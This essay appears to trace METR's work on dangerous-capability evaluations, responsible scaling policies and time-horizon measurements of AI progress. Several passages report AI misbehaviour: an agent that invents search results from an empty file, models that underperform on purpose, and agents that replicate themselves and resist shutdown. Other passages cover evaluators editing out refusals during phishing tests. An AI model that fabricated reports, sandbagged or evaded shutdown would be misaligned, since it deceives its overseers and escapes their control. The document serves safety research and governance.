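# METR's case for building AI governance on dangerous-capability evaluations

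## The 2023 argument: find out what AI systems can do

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do without human help, and whether those abilities could lead to severe harm. It began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Beth Barnes, who ran the project, had earlier worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, according to METR's *Beth Barnes* page. ARC Evals' first home page listed Paul Christiano, then ARC's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, as its two advisers. The group announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR in December.

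The group's central claim is that companies and governments can manage severe risks from AI only if someone can measure what AI systems are able to do. It proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could do something that would make severe harm possible, whatever it tends to do in normal use. For example, a chatbot that declines to write a fraudulent email may still be able to write one, and a thief with a copy of the model can train it to stop refusing. In a 2023 interview titled *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes said she wanted someone to check whether dangerous systems are safe before developers build them, and certainly before the systems get access to the internet.

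### Working backwards from a catastrophe

Barnes set out the reasoning in a 2023 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. If an AI system caused an existential catastrophe, someone must have chosen to build or release it, and Barnes thought it unlikely that they meant harm. More probably, they wrongly believed the system was safe, or they knew it was risky but felt they had no better option because they expected a rival to do something dangerous anyway. A decision could also involve a mix of the two.

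A credible test removes the mistake directly, since nobody who trusts the result will go on believing that a dangerous model is safe. Pressure from rivals takes more work. A developer in a race gains little from learning that its model is dangerous if it expects everyone else to press on. But a sufficiently concrete test gives developers something to sign: once a model can do this, its developer must have these protections in place. If the rivals sign too, holding back no longer means losing to someone more reckless. Barnes also thought that people who disagree about AI might find such a promise easier to make than a flat restriction, because a developer who doesn't expect dangerous abilities any time soon gives up little by agreeing to act if they appear. (Responsible scaling policies, which the group began promoting that September, have this conditional form.)

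The weak point is the condition that rivals sign too. Barnes proposed writing good standards early, getting friendly companies to adopt them, and then giving governments a finished text to make mandatory. She cited nuclear energy and gene editing as industries where regulation had a very large effect, but acknowledged that whether the effect was good is a separate question.

Evaluators repeat her procedure for each generation of models. They write down a threat model, the most plausible path by which the system could cause a catastrophe. They then work out what ability the system would need to follow that path, design a concrete test for it, and set a threshold. As long as the system scores below the threshold, they can rule out that path.

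For the models of 2023, the team chose a path in which an AI system gathers resources, copies itself across the internet and becomes hard to shut down. This could start with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or with an agent that nobody notices among a company's millions of paying customers. Barnes argued that many different disaster scenarios include such a stage, and that it probably comes before more exotic ones, such as an AI rapidly improving itself. She acknowledged that this path doesn't cover every danger. A model with narrow biological skills might help someone build a weapon even if it were hopeless as an agent, and a chatbot might sway many users in one direction without being able to carry out tasks.

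The tests needed a lot of human labour. People had to play the victim of a scam, judge whether the model had finished a task, and sometimes fix its mistakes to see how close it was to succeeding. Barnes wasn't very worried about the expense, because a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can spend a few percent of that on checking the result. She worried more about subjectivity, since a standard isn't much use if the verdict depends on whether the auditor likes the company. She proposed detailed written procedures and accepted that the tests would still require some trust.

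She expected the benefit to be modest. Success might give researchers something like an extra year, at a point when models are very capable and they could use both the time and the models for safety work. She did not expect to postpone dangerous systems indefinitely, and said she was unsure exactly how evaluations would help.

### The text-davinci-003 example

Barnes illustrated the method with text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models. Her team had wrapped it in a small program, known as scaffolding, that let it run commands on a server, write out its reasoning, and delegate subtasks to fresh copies of itself. The model's task was to improve this program by adding an indicator of how much space remained in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. A competent agent would find the file, read the code, make the change, test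 it, and switch to the new version.

The first copy sensibly began by delegating a subtask, which was to find where the code already dealt with the context window. The second copy ran a reasonable search command and directed the output to a notes file. It then opened the file, which was empty. It nevertheless wrote that it had found matches, made up a summary of them, and sent the summary to the first copy.

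Barnes said fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) might have fixed that particular error. She doubted it could fix the model as a whole, which mixed up the server, the program and its own weights, lost track of anything long, and quite often deleted all the files on the server it was running on. The failure therefore counted as evidence of safety. Surviving on the internet while people tried to shut it down would take every skill this task required and many more, so a system that can't add a reminder to its own prompt without breaking itself is very unlikely to manage it.

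### The August 2023 agent study

ARC Evals published a fuller version of this work in August 2023 as *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers called the ability they were looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They did not require that the system be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted the threshold to bound the risk even if the weights leaked.

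The researchers built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks, for 48 runs in total. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing a real student (who had consented) for university login details. The researchers wanted to know what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do, so when a model refused, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. That was usually enough, but one phishing run needed ten such edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

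The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest of the twelve tasks. In the phishing attempt that Kinniment and colleagues describe most fully, the agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page, and then repeatedly clicked the wrong element on a web-hosting site. When asked to make sure its own program would always restart after a crash, the Claude agent issued a command that would have killed the program if it had really been running on that machine.

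The researchers picked tasks easier than real replication, so an agent that fails most of them is almost certainly far from the threshold, but one that passed them all might still be unable to replicate in practice. The negative result also covers only the agents tested. Better scaffolding, fine-tuning or a larger model could each change it. There was already a hint of this in the data, where the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and harmless, completed a few tasks that an earlier version could not. Kinniment and colleagues said their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

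The caution was justified, and the results are now out of date. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that AI systems copied themselves, one of the abilities on the 2023 list, less than two years after the earlier agents were getting stuck in loops.

### Does publishing the results speed up AI?

Showing what AI agents can nearly do also shows developers what to work on next. OpenAI described ARC Evals' early tests in the document it released with GPT-4, and the creator of Auto-GPT, a popular open-source agent, said that the description had inspired him. ARC Evals reported this in *Managing risks of our own work* (August 2023), adding that someone would probably have built a similar agent soon anyway. It withheld the transcripts and the detailed account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses because some reviewers had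 serious concerns, although its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk. It also set up a *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* to hold it to account. By December 2023 the study included a table of every agent's failures and a link to full transcripts, but still not the agents' code.

Christiano argued for openness about what AI systems can do in a July 2023 post, which he wrote at the team's request but in his own name. He argued that developers who underestimate their models underinvest in precautions. Arguments about security, for instance, depend on how much damage a stolen model could do, and therefore on its capabilities. He expected evidence of dangerous abilities to be among the main things that prompt governments to act, unless there was a dramatic accident. Even a careful company can fail if it underestimates its system, for example by assuming that the system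 can't tell a test from the real world. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

Against this he set the cost of acceleration, and here he offered some arithmetic. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. Cheap improvements to agents were therefore lying around, and someone would pick them up quickly once more money arrived. If researchers find them now, progress comes sooner today but has less room to jump later. Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day now would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day later, with powerful systems available to study and governments paying attention, is worth about two days now. Write r for the share of a day regained and v for the value of a later day, measured in present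 days:

net effect = r × v − 1 = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

Losing one day now and regaining half a day later (r = 0.5) breaks even if time is worth twice as much later (v = 2). Nobody has measured r or v. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, which with v = 2 give anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He thought v might be well above 2, which would increase the gain. One reader replied that practice in building agents now would also make people faster at exploiting stronger models later, which would reduce it.

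But the sum counts only the effects of acceleration, not what people learn from the results. If those effects come to about zero, even a small benefit from better understanding the results makes sharing them worthwhile. For sharing information about AI capabilities in general, Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits are 5 to 10 times greater than the harm from acceleration. He gave several reasons for thinking the harm is small. One was the trade-off just described, in which faster progress now is partly offset by slower progress later, when time matters more. Another was that the people pushing AI forward already know their models well and are already pushing hard, so published tests mostly inform everyone else.

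Before funding more such measurement, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether they agreed with the idea. Thirty replied to her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative, though more than a third of respondents felt torn or found the question complicated. Cotra chose the sample, and she disclosed that she is married to Christiano, which made ARC Evals ineligible for the money. The survey is decent evidence that she was not overriding her field, but much weaker evidence that the field was right.

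Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four who had no idea, raised a problem that has little to do with acceleration. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for how to respond once they revealed dangerous capabilities.

### Habryka's prediction

Christiano had another reason to be relaxed about agents, because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents of 2023 worked through steps written in ordinary language, and a person could read and judge each step. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He expected companies to train agents end to end, by reinforcement learning in complicated simulated environments, where the system is rewarded for finishing the whole task and doesn't have to work in readable steps. He also expected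 the written reasoning to become a less faithful guide to what the model was doing. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and offered to bet on it.

Habryka was right about the training method. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of firms building environments that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 to better environments of this sort, though this is an expectation rather than a measurement. But models' reasoning stayed readable for longer than Habryka's picture might suggest. In a 2025 interview, *The most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes said models were still not very good at reasoning except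 out loud in English, where people can monitor it, and warned that this might be about to end.

This only partly weakens the case for publishing. Christiano regarded the safety of agents and the value of public knowledge as separate reasons, either of them sufficient, and Habryka himself guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. But the idea that faster progress on agents is safe has not held up well.

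### Safe because incapable

Barnes said little in her talk about alignment, or whether an AI system's aims match what its developers intend. Anticipating the question, she explained that when her team tried to get text-davinci-003 to do dangerous things, it failed because it lacked the ability, not because it refused. She said this inability was the only reason to feel safe. The August study supports her point. The models refused some steps, but the agents still failed after an overseer edited out the refusals.

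ARC Evals treated "This AI model can't autonomously replicate" as an example of a safety argument, by which it meant a simple case that anyone can check against evidence. Its great merit is that it requires no theory of what the model wants. It also has an expiry date, as Barnes said at the time. She expected that evaluators would one day face a model which probably could do the dangerous thing and declined to, and then they would have to ask whether they had tried all the relevant circumstances, and whether the model was only behaving well until its moment came. (METR's 2026 assessments inside AI companies deal with models of that kind.)

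For the period in between, she suggested that evaluators could check whether a model has the abilities that sustained deception requires, such as planning several steps ahead before it answers. If they suspected it of underperforming on purpose, they could fine-tune it on the task, since a model would need to be extraordinarily capable to resist that training. They could also test at short intervals during training so that they didn't miss a large jump in ability.

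On its home page, ARC Evals suggested that strong security and tight limits on what a model may do, or a demonstration that the model is aligned, could replace incapability as the argument for safety. For models that crossed the replication threshold, it sketched requirements for protection against theft, monitoring for unintended actions, and reliable behaviour, but it had not yet decided whether to turn the sketch into a standard.

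## Responsible scaling policies: tying test results to action

METR turned its sketch into a full proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in September 2023. It asked each AI developer to state what level of AI ability the developer could handle safely with its current protective measures, and at what point it would stop deploying or improving its models until those measures got better. Protective measures include security against theft, limits on use, monitoring and alignment work. "Scaling" covers any gain in ability, whether from a larger model, better tools or more fine-tuning. METR credited Christiano with much of the content.

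METR wanted every policy to have five parts. The limits are the specific observations that would show that continuing is, or might well be, unsafe. The protections are the measures a developer needs to contain a catastrophic risk. Evaluation covers how the developer will catch early signs that a model is nearing a limit. In the response part, the developer commits to pause further improvements if a model passes a limit and the developer can't strengthen its protections quickly, and to be cautious enough with any dangerous model it already has. Accountability covers how outsiders can check and criticise all this, and how the developer avoids changing the policy in a rush or in secret.

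METR hoped, as Barnes had in her talk, that a conditional promise would attract people who disagree about AI, from supporters of a moratorium to those who think it is too early to worry. That depends on the tests being accurate enough.

### From a bioweapons test to a halt

One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Someone with enough expertise in biology can probably build a dangerous weapon already, but METR worries that a model would make that expertise widely available. Suppose a developer has promised to test for this ability and finds it in a new model.

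The developer must then ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model's help with bioweapons. This might require monitoring, restrictions on use, or training the model to refuse very reliably. The developer must also secure the weights well enough that nobody malicious can steal them to get around those controls.

If the usage controls are inadequate, the developer must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If the security is inadequate, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves. A developer that meets both requirements can keep deploying the model, which matters because the same abilities would probably help medical research.

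The halt therefore depends on how a model's abilities compare with the protections around it, and a developer can end it by improving the protections. But METR thought that if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed up progress towards such a model, adequate protection might require major scientific advances, and a policy might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

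Anthropic published the first policy of this kind the same month, with a threshold for autonomous replication. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), Christiano put the chance that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at more than 90%. A commenter on the post, apparently Barnes, agreed but stressed the testing method, which the commenter had helped to draft. The evaluators would count a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, spend about $1,000 on computing for each task, and fine-tune the model on similar tasks first. These choices make it less likely that a dangerous model will look safe.

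### When rivals will not stop

METR acknowledged that its proposal could increase risk if careful developers slowed down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested that a policy could include an exception for a developer that believes the risk from other developers' continued scaling is unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. In some such situations, the developer could keep scaling while working with governments on immediate limits on all developers, itself included.

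The developer must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its scaling is no longer safe. It must also make clear that the catastrophic risks are immediate, that its own systems contribute to them, and that it is accountable for the decision to continue.

The exception lifts the halt when competition is most intense. A company that publicly called its own product a catastrophic danger would get a government's attention. But the developer judges whether the conditions hold, and a developer that doesn't want to make the announcement has a reason to conclude that its model is still under the limit.

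### Good tests and the timing of regulation

METR described voluntary policies as practice for binding rules. Companies could adopt them quickly and find out which tests to run and which protections work. Regulators could later start from procedures that had already been tried, and hire people with experience. Barnes had similarly said in her 2023 talk that she wanted standards ready for governments to make mandatory.

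Some readers took this as advice to lawmakers to wait. On 26 October 2023, METR edited the post to add that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried the original might give the impression that these policies are a good replacement for regulation, and that conditional pauses are a good replacement for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

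METR held that good rules need good tests, not that lawmakers should wait for those tests. A law that stops development once a model can help build a bioweapon is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has that ability. But governments can require better security or more disclosure before anyone agrees on a threshold, and a flat moratorium needs no test of dangerous capabilities.

Christiano and Barnes, speaking for themselves, went further than METR's post. Christiano also said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He thought a lasting, global and enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than even very good policies. He didn't want a pause to be the only option, because it would be politically difficult and have major downsides.

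He also guessed that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. When a reader called this wild, he explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI. The reader then revised their own estimate, but only to a reduction of about 1.25 times. Neither figure is based on data. They disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is, and so about whether a pause of many years and a thousand times more effort would make much difference.

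In the comment that appears to be hers, Barnes wrote that an individual company or country could defend continuing AI development if it had a good enough plan for detecting danger, but that continuing wasn't sensible for the world as a whole. She put the chance that better scaffolding and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of existing agents at roughly 1 in 1,000, and given that chance, she would not be scaling up current systems if she ran the world. Neither she nor Christiano thought that governments should wait for the measurements to be ready before acting.

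### What the companies published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page shows that six of the other eight, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

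The table sorts METR's counts by the five parts of its 2023 proposal.

| Part of the proposal | Element METR looked for | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Evaluation | Drawing out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
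| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Accountability | Plans for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promised safeguards and some form of oversight, but fewer made the promises that tie a test result to a halt. In the first edition of the report, from August 2024, METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied, so the idea weakened as more companies adopted it. Five of the twelve policies don't commit to drawing out a model's full abilities, and without that commitment a low score may only show that the testers didn't try very hard. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some cover autonomous replication, where METR's own work began. These counts record only whether an element is present,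 and METR adds that listing a policy is not an endorsement.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that "scaling" was the wrong word. He thought Anthropic had something close to a policy for responsible deployment, but that no company had shown an adequate policy on which models it would train. METR's design covers training, because a developer with poor security has to stop building more models with the dangerous ability. The counts for halting deployment and halting development are also nearly equal.

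But the wording of individual policies gives Mowshowitz some support. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, has two thresholds. At "High", OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a model and robust safeguards before it deploys one. It must have those safeguards during development only at "Critical", the threshold for kinds of threat with no ready precedent.

### Ambiguous thresholds

Anthropic has worked under such a policy for longer than any other company and has revised it eight times. In October 2024 it downgraded the replication threshold that METR had helped to design. Reaching that threshold would now prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically trigger stronger protections, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require them. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a positive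 argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It moved full assessments from every three months to every six, or sooner after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, because the old schedule had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

The biological threshold worked more as METR had intended. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included tighter security and classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the policy led it to build these protections.

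Anthropic did so without knowing whether its models had crossed the line. In announcing its 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Caution was enough to settle the matter inside the company, but it gave Anthropic only a weak case for asking competitors or governments to act.

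Open Philanthropy had warned in a request for research proposals, which closed in April 2025, that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Existing tests were too easy or missed important risks, and few could show that a serious risk was present rather than absent. Researchers also couldn't predict how much later improvements would add to a model's abilities, and outside evaluators had trouble getting access. Open Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $0.2 million to $5 million, for work on these problems.

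METR doesn't really dispute any of this. In its 2023 post, it acknowledged that evaluators might never find measures that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, but it still judged the policies clearly better than none. ASL-3 is decent evidence for that view, because a company installed real protections based on an inconclusive result. The approach works much less well when the next step is expensive and the developer has to persuade others to take it too.

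### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy, which it had previously described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy had always included an exception for reckless rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version allowed it to do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

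Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security against state-backed thieves, for example, is now a recommendation. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that their models are safe, it also commits to delay until it matches them.

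Both commitments depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic has found hard to pin down. In the July 2026 version a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. As an illustration, Anthropic supposes that computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year. Together they give a ninefold gain, and doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

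(3 × 3)² = 81

So progress would have to reach about 81-fold in a year. (METR examined Anthropic's threshold for automated research in its 2026 assessments.)

METR's 2023 exception and Anthropic's new policy both let a developer continue because of its rivals. Under METR's version the developer must stop unless it can justify continuing, whereas Anthropic now continues unless it has strong evidence about its competitors that would oblige it to wait. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which it describes as mostly a clarification.

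The new policy still requires much of the admission that METR wanted. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and partly justifies continuing by pointing to other developers, it must also explain how it compares with them, what good it expects continuing to do, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. But outside review is mandatory only for a highly capable model whose public report omits important information.

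Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, had helped frame the 2023 proposal and saw an early draft of the revision. He told TIME the change was a sign that Anthropic saw a need for "triage mode" in its safety planning, because capabilities were advancing faster than the methods for assessing and reducing risk (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones, though he granted that people had easily come to think the commitments were more binding. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

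Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, because they thought candour was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also report one of Anthropic's arguments against the original design, which is that it gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. Heavier consequences give a developer more reason to interpret test results in its own favour, and METR's scheme left much of the interpretation to developers.

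Nate Soares complained that there was no workable plan for responding once evaluations revealed dangerous capabilities. The response part of METR's proposal was meant to be such a plan. Christiano accepted much of Soares's concern. He wrote in 2023 that managing risks seemed extremely difficult even once they appear, and that almost all of the danger came from failing to manage them. But he thought that clear evidence of hazardous capabilities, together with good standards, would make a pause much more feasible.

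The plan worked for moderate biological risks, and Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. Anthropic withdrew the unilateral promise for the higher levels before anything had tested it. It cited a RAND report which found that the strictest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. So far Soares looks right about the dangers he cared about most.

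### What became law

State lawmakers began requiring these frameworks before the tests had improved. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53 as requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their most advanced models. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

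In the European Union, a Code of Practice fills in the detail of the AI Act for companies that sign it. For each systemic risk they identify, these companies must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as what a model tends to do. At least one tier must be a level the model hasn't yet reached, so a company can't rely only on limits it has already passed.

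These rules adopted the threshold and the published framework from the voluntary policies, and California also made following the framework a legal duty. But California lets developers choose their own thresholds, and the EU measure has each company define its own tiers. Neither provision sets a capability level at which every developer must stop, so a company can keep its legal duty light by writing an undemanding framework. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, which leaves it free to revise its voluntary policy on its own terms.

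METR hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a trial run, and this has therefore partly happened. The order of events also shows that regulation can come before the tests are mature, as long as it asks developers to explain and follow their own procedures. A rule that stopped every company at the same threshold would depend much more on the tests, because a company told to stop would dispute an ambiguous result.

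Better tests alone might not bring about such a rule. Anthropic blames the slow progress partly on uncertain evidence, but also on a political climate that favours competitiveness and economic growth. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

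## Time horizons: a public measure of AI progress

Each capability threshold in company policies concerns a particular danger and needs its own test. After METR's 2023 agent study, for example, nobody could tell how far the agents were from autonomous replication or how soon a later model would get there. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) adds that models master new benchmarks faster and faster. Researchers therefore lacked a common scale for systems as different as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

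METR proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers can apply the measure to models released years apart, and outsiders can follow it on a chart. If it grows steadily, governments and companies can estimate when models will reach a worrying level and prepare in advance. Kwa and colleagues write that benchmarks able to track and forecast abilities "form the foundation for responsible AI governance and risk mitigation".

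METR chose task length as its measure because agents usually have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025).

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were small steps in software development that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Another seven were machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

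METR hired people with about five years' relevant experience, gave them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and timed them. These people made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.

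They then ran each model about eight times on each task. A program scored the results, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, they used human performance as the pass mark.

Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of h, the chance p of completing a task of length t is:

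p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5, so the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length (an invented figure). A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so:

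p = σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2) ≈ 0.23

The agent completes such tasks about 23% of the time. To find its 80% horizon, note that σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and a task that much shorter than an hour takes about 12 minutes:

60 / 2^2.31 ≈ 12

This gap is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 80% horizon is more relevant to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

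The time horizon describes how hard a task an AI system can do, though people often take it for the length of time the system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

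### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. GPT-2, released six years earlier, had a horizon of two seconds. Over that period the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months.

METR argued that forecasts from this trend could be roughly right even if the measurements were far off. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would be about 3.3 doublings behind where they seemed to be. At seven months per doubling, any given milestone would arrive just under two years later than forecast.

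In January, METR (2026) revised the task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15, and repairing others that were confusing or that models could cheat on. On the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old ones. For models since 2024, it was 89 days. The revision also changed the estimates for individual models, even though the models themselves were the same.

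| Model | Horizon on the original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the revised tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Time-horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

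In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The difference between the two doubling times is easier to see as growth over a year:

seven months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3-fold
3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10-fold

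The figures of one hour in 2025 and 27 hours in 2026 come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate. The doubling times are hard to compare for the same reason. The November rate is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR calculated in January for models since 2024, which could mean that progress slowed or only that the tasks changed. In 2025, METR said it was fairly confident of between one and four doublings a year. The November rate of 3.3 doublings a year is within that range.

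Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI system either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in those years. This effect can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty does rise almost steadily with the logarithm of human time for longer tasks.

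### When models outgrow the tasks

METR built a scale that could cover many generations of models, but it needs tasks that the best model fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but was writing for herself, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. With so few failures, METR can't distinguish a very good model from an even better one. In May it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

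In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is closer to her first forecast, but it used harder tasks, so the result doesn't show which forecast was better.

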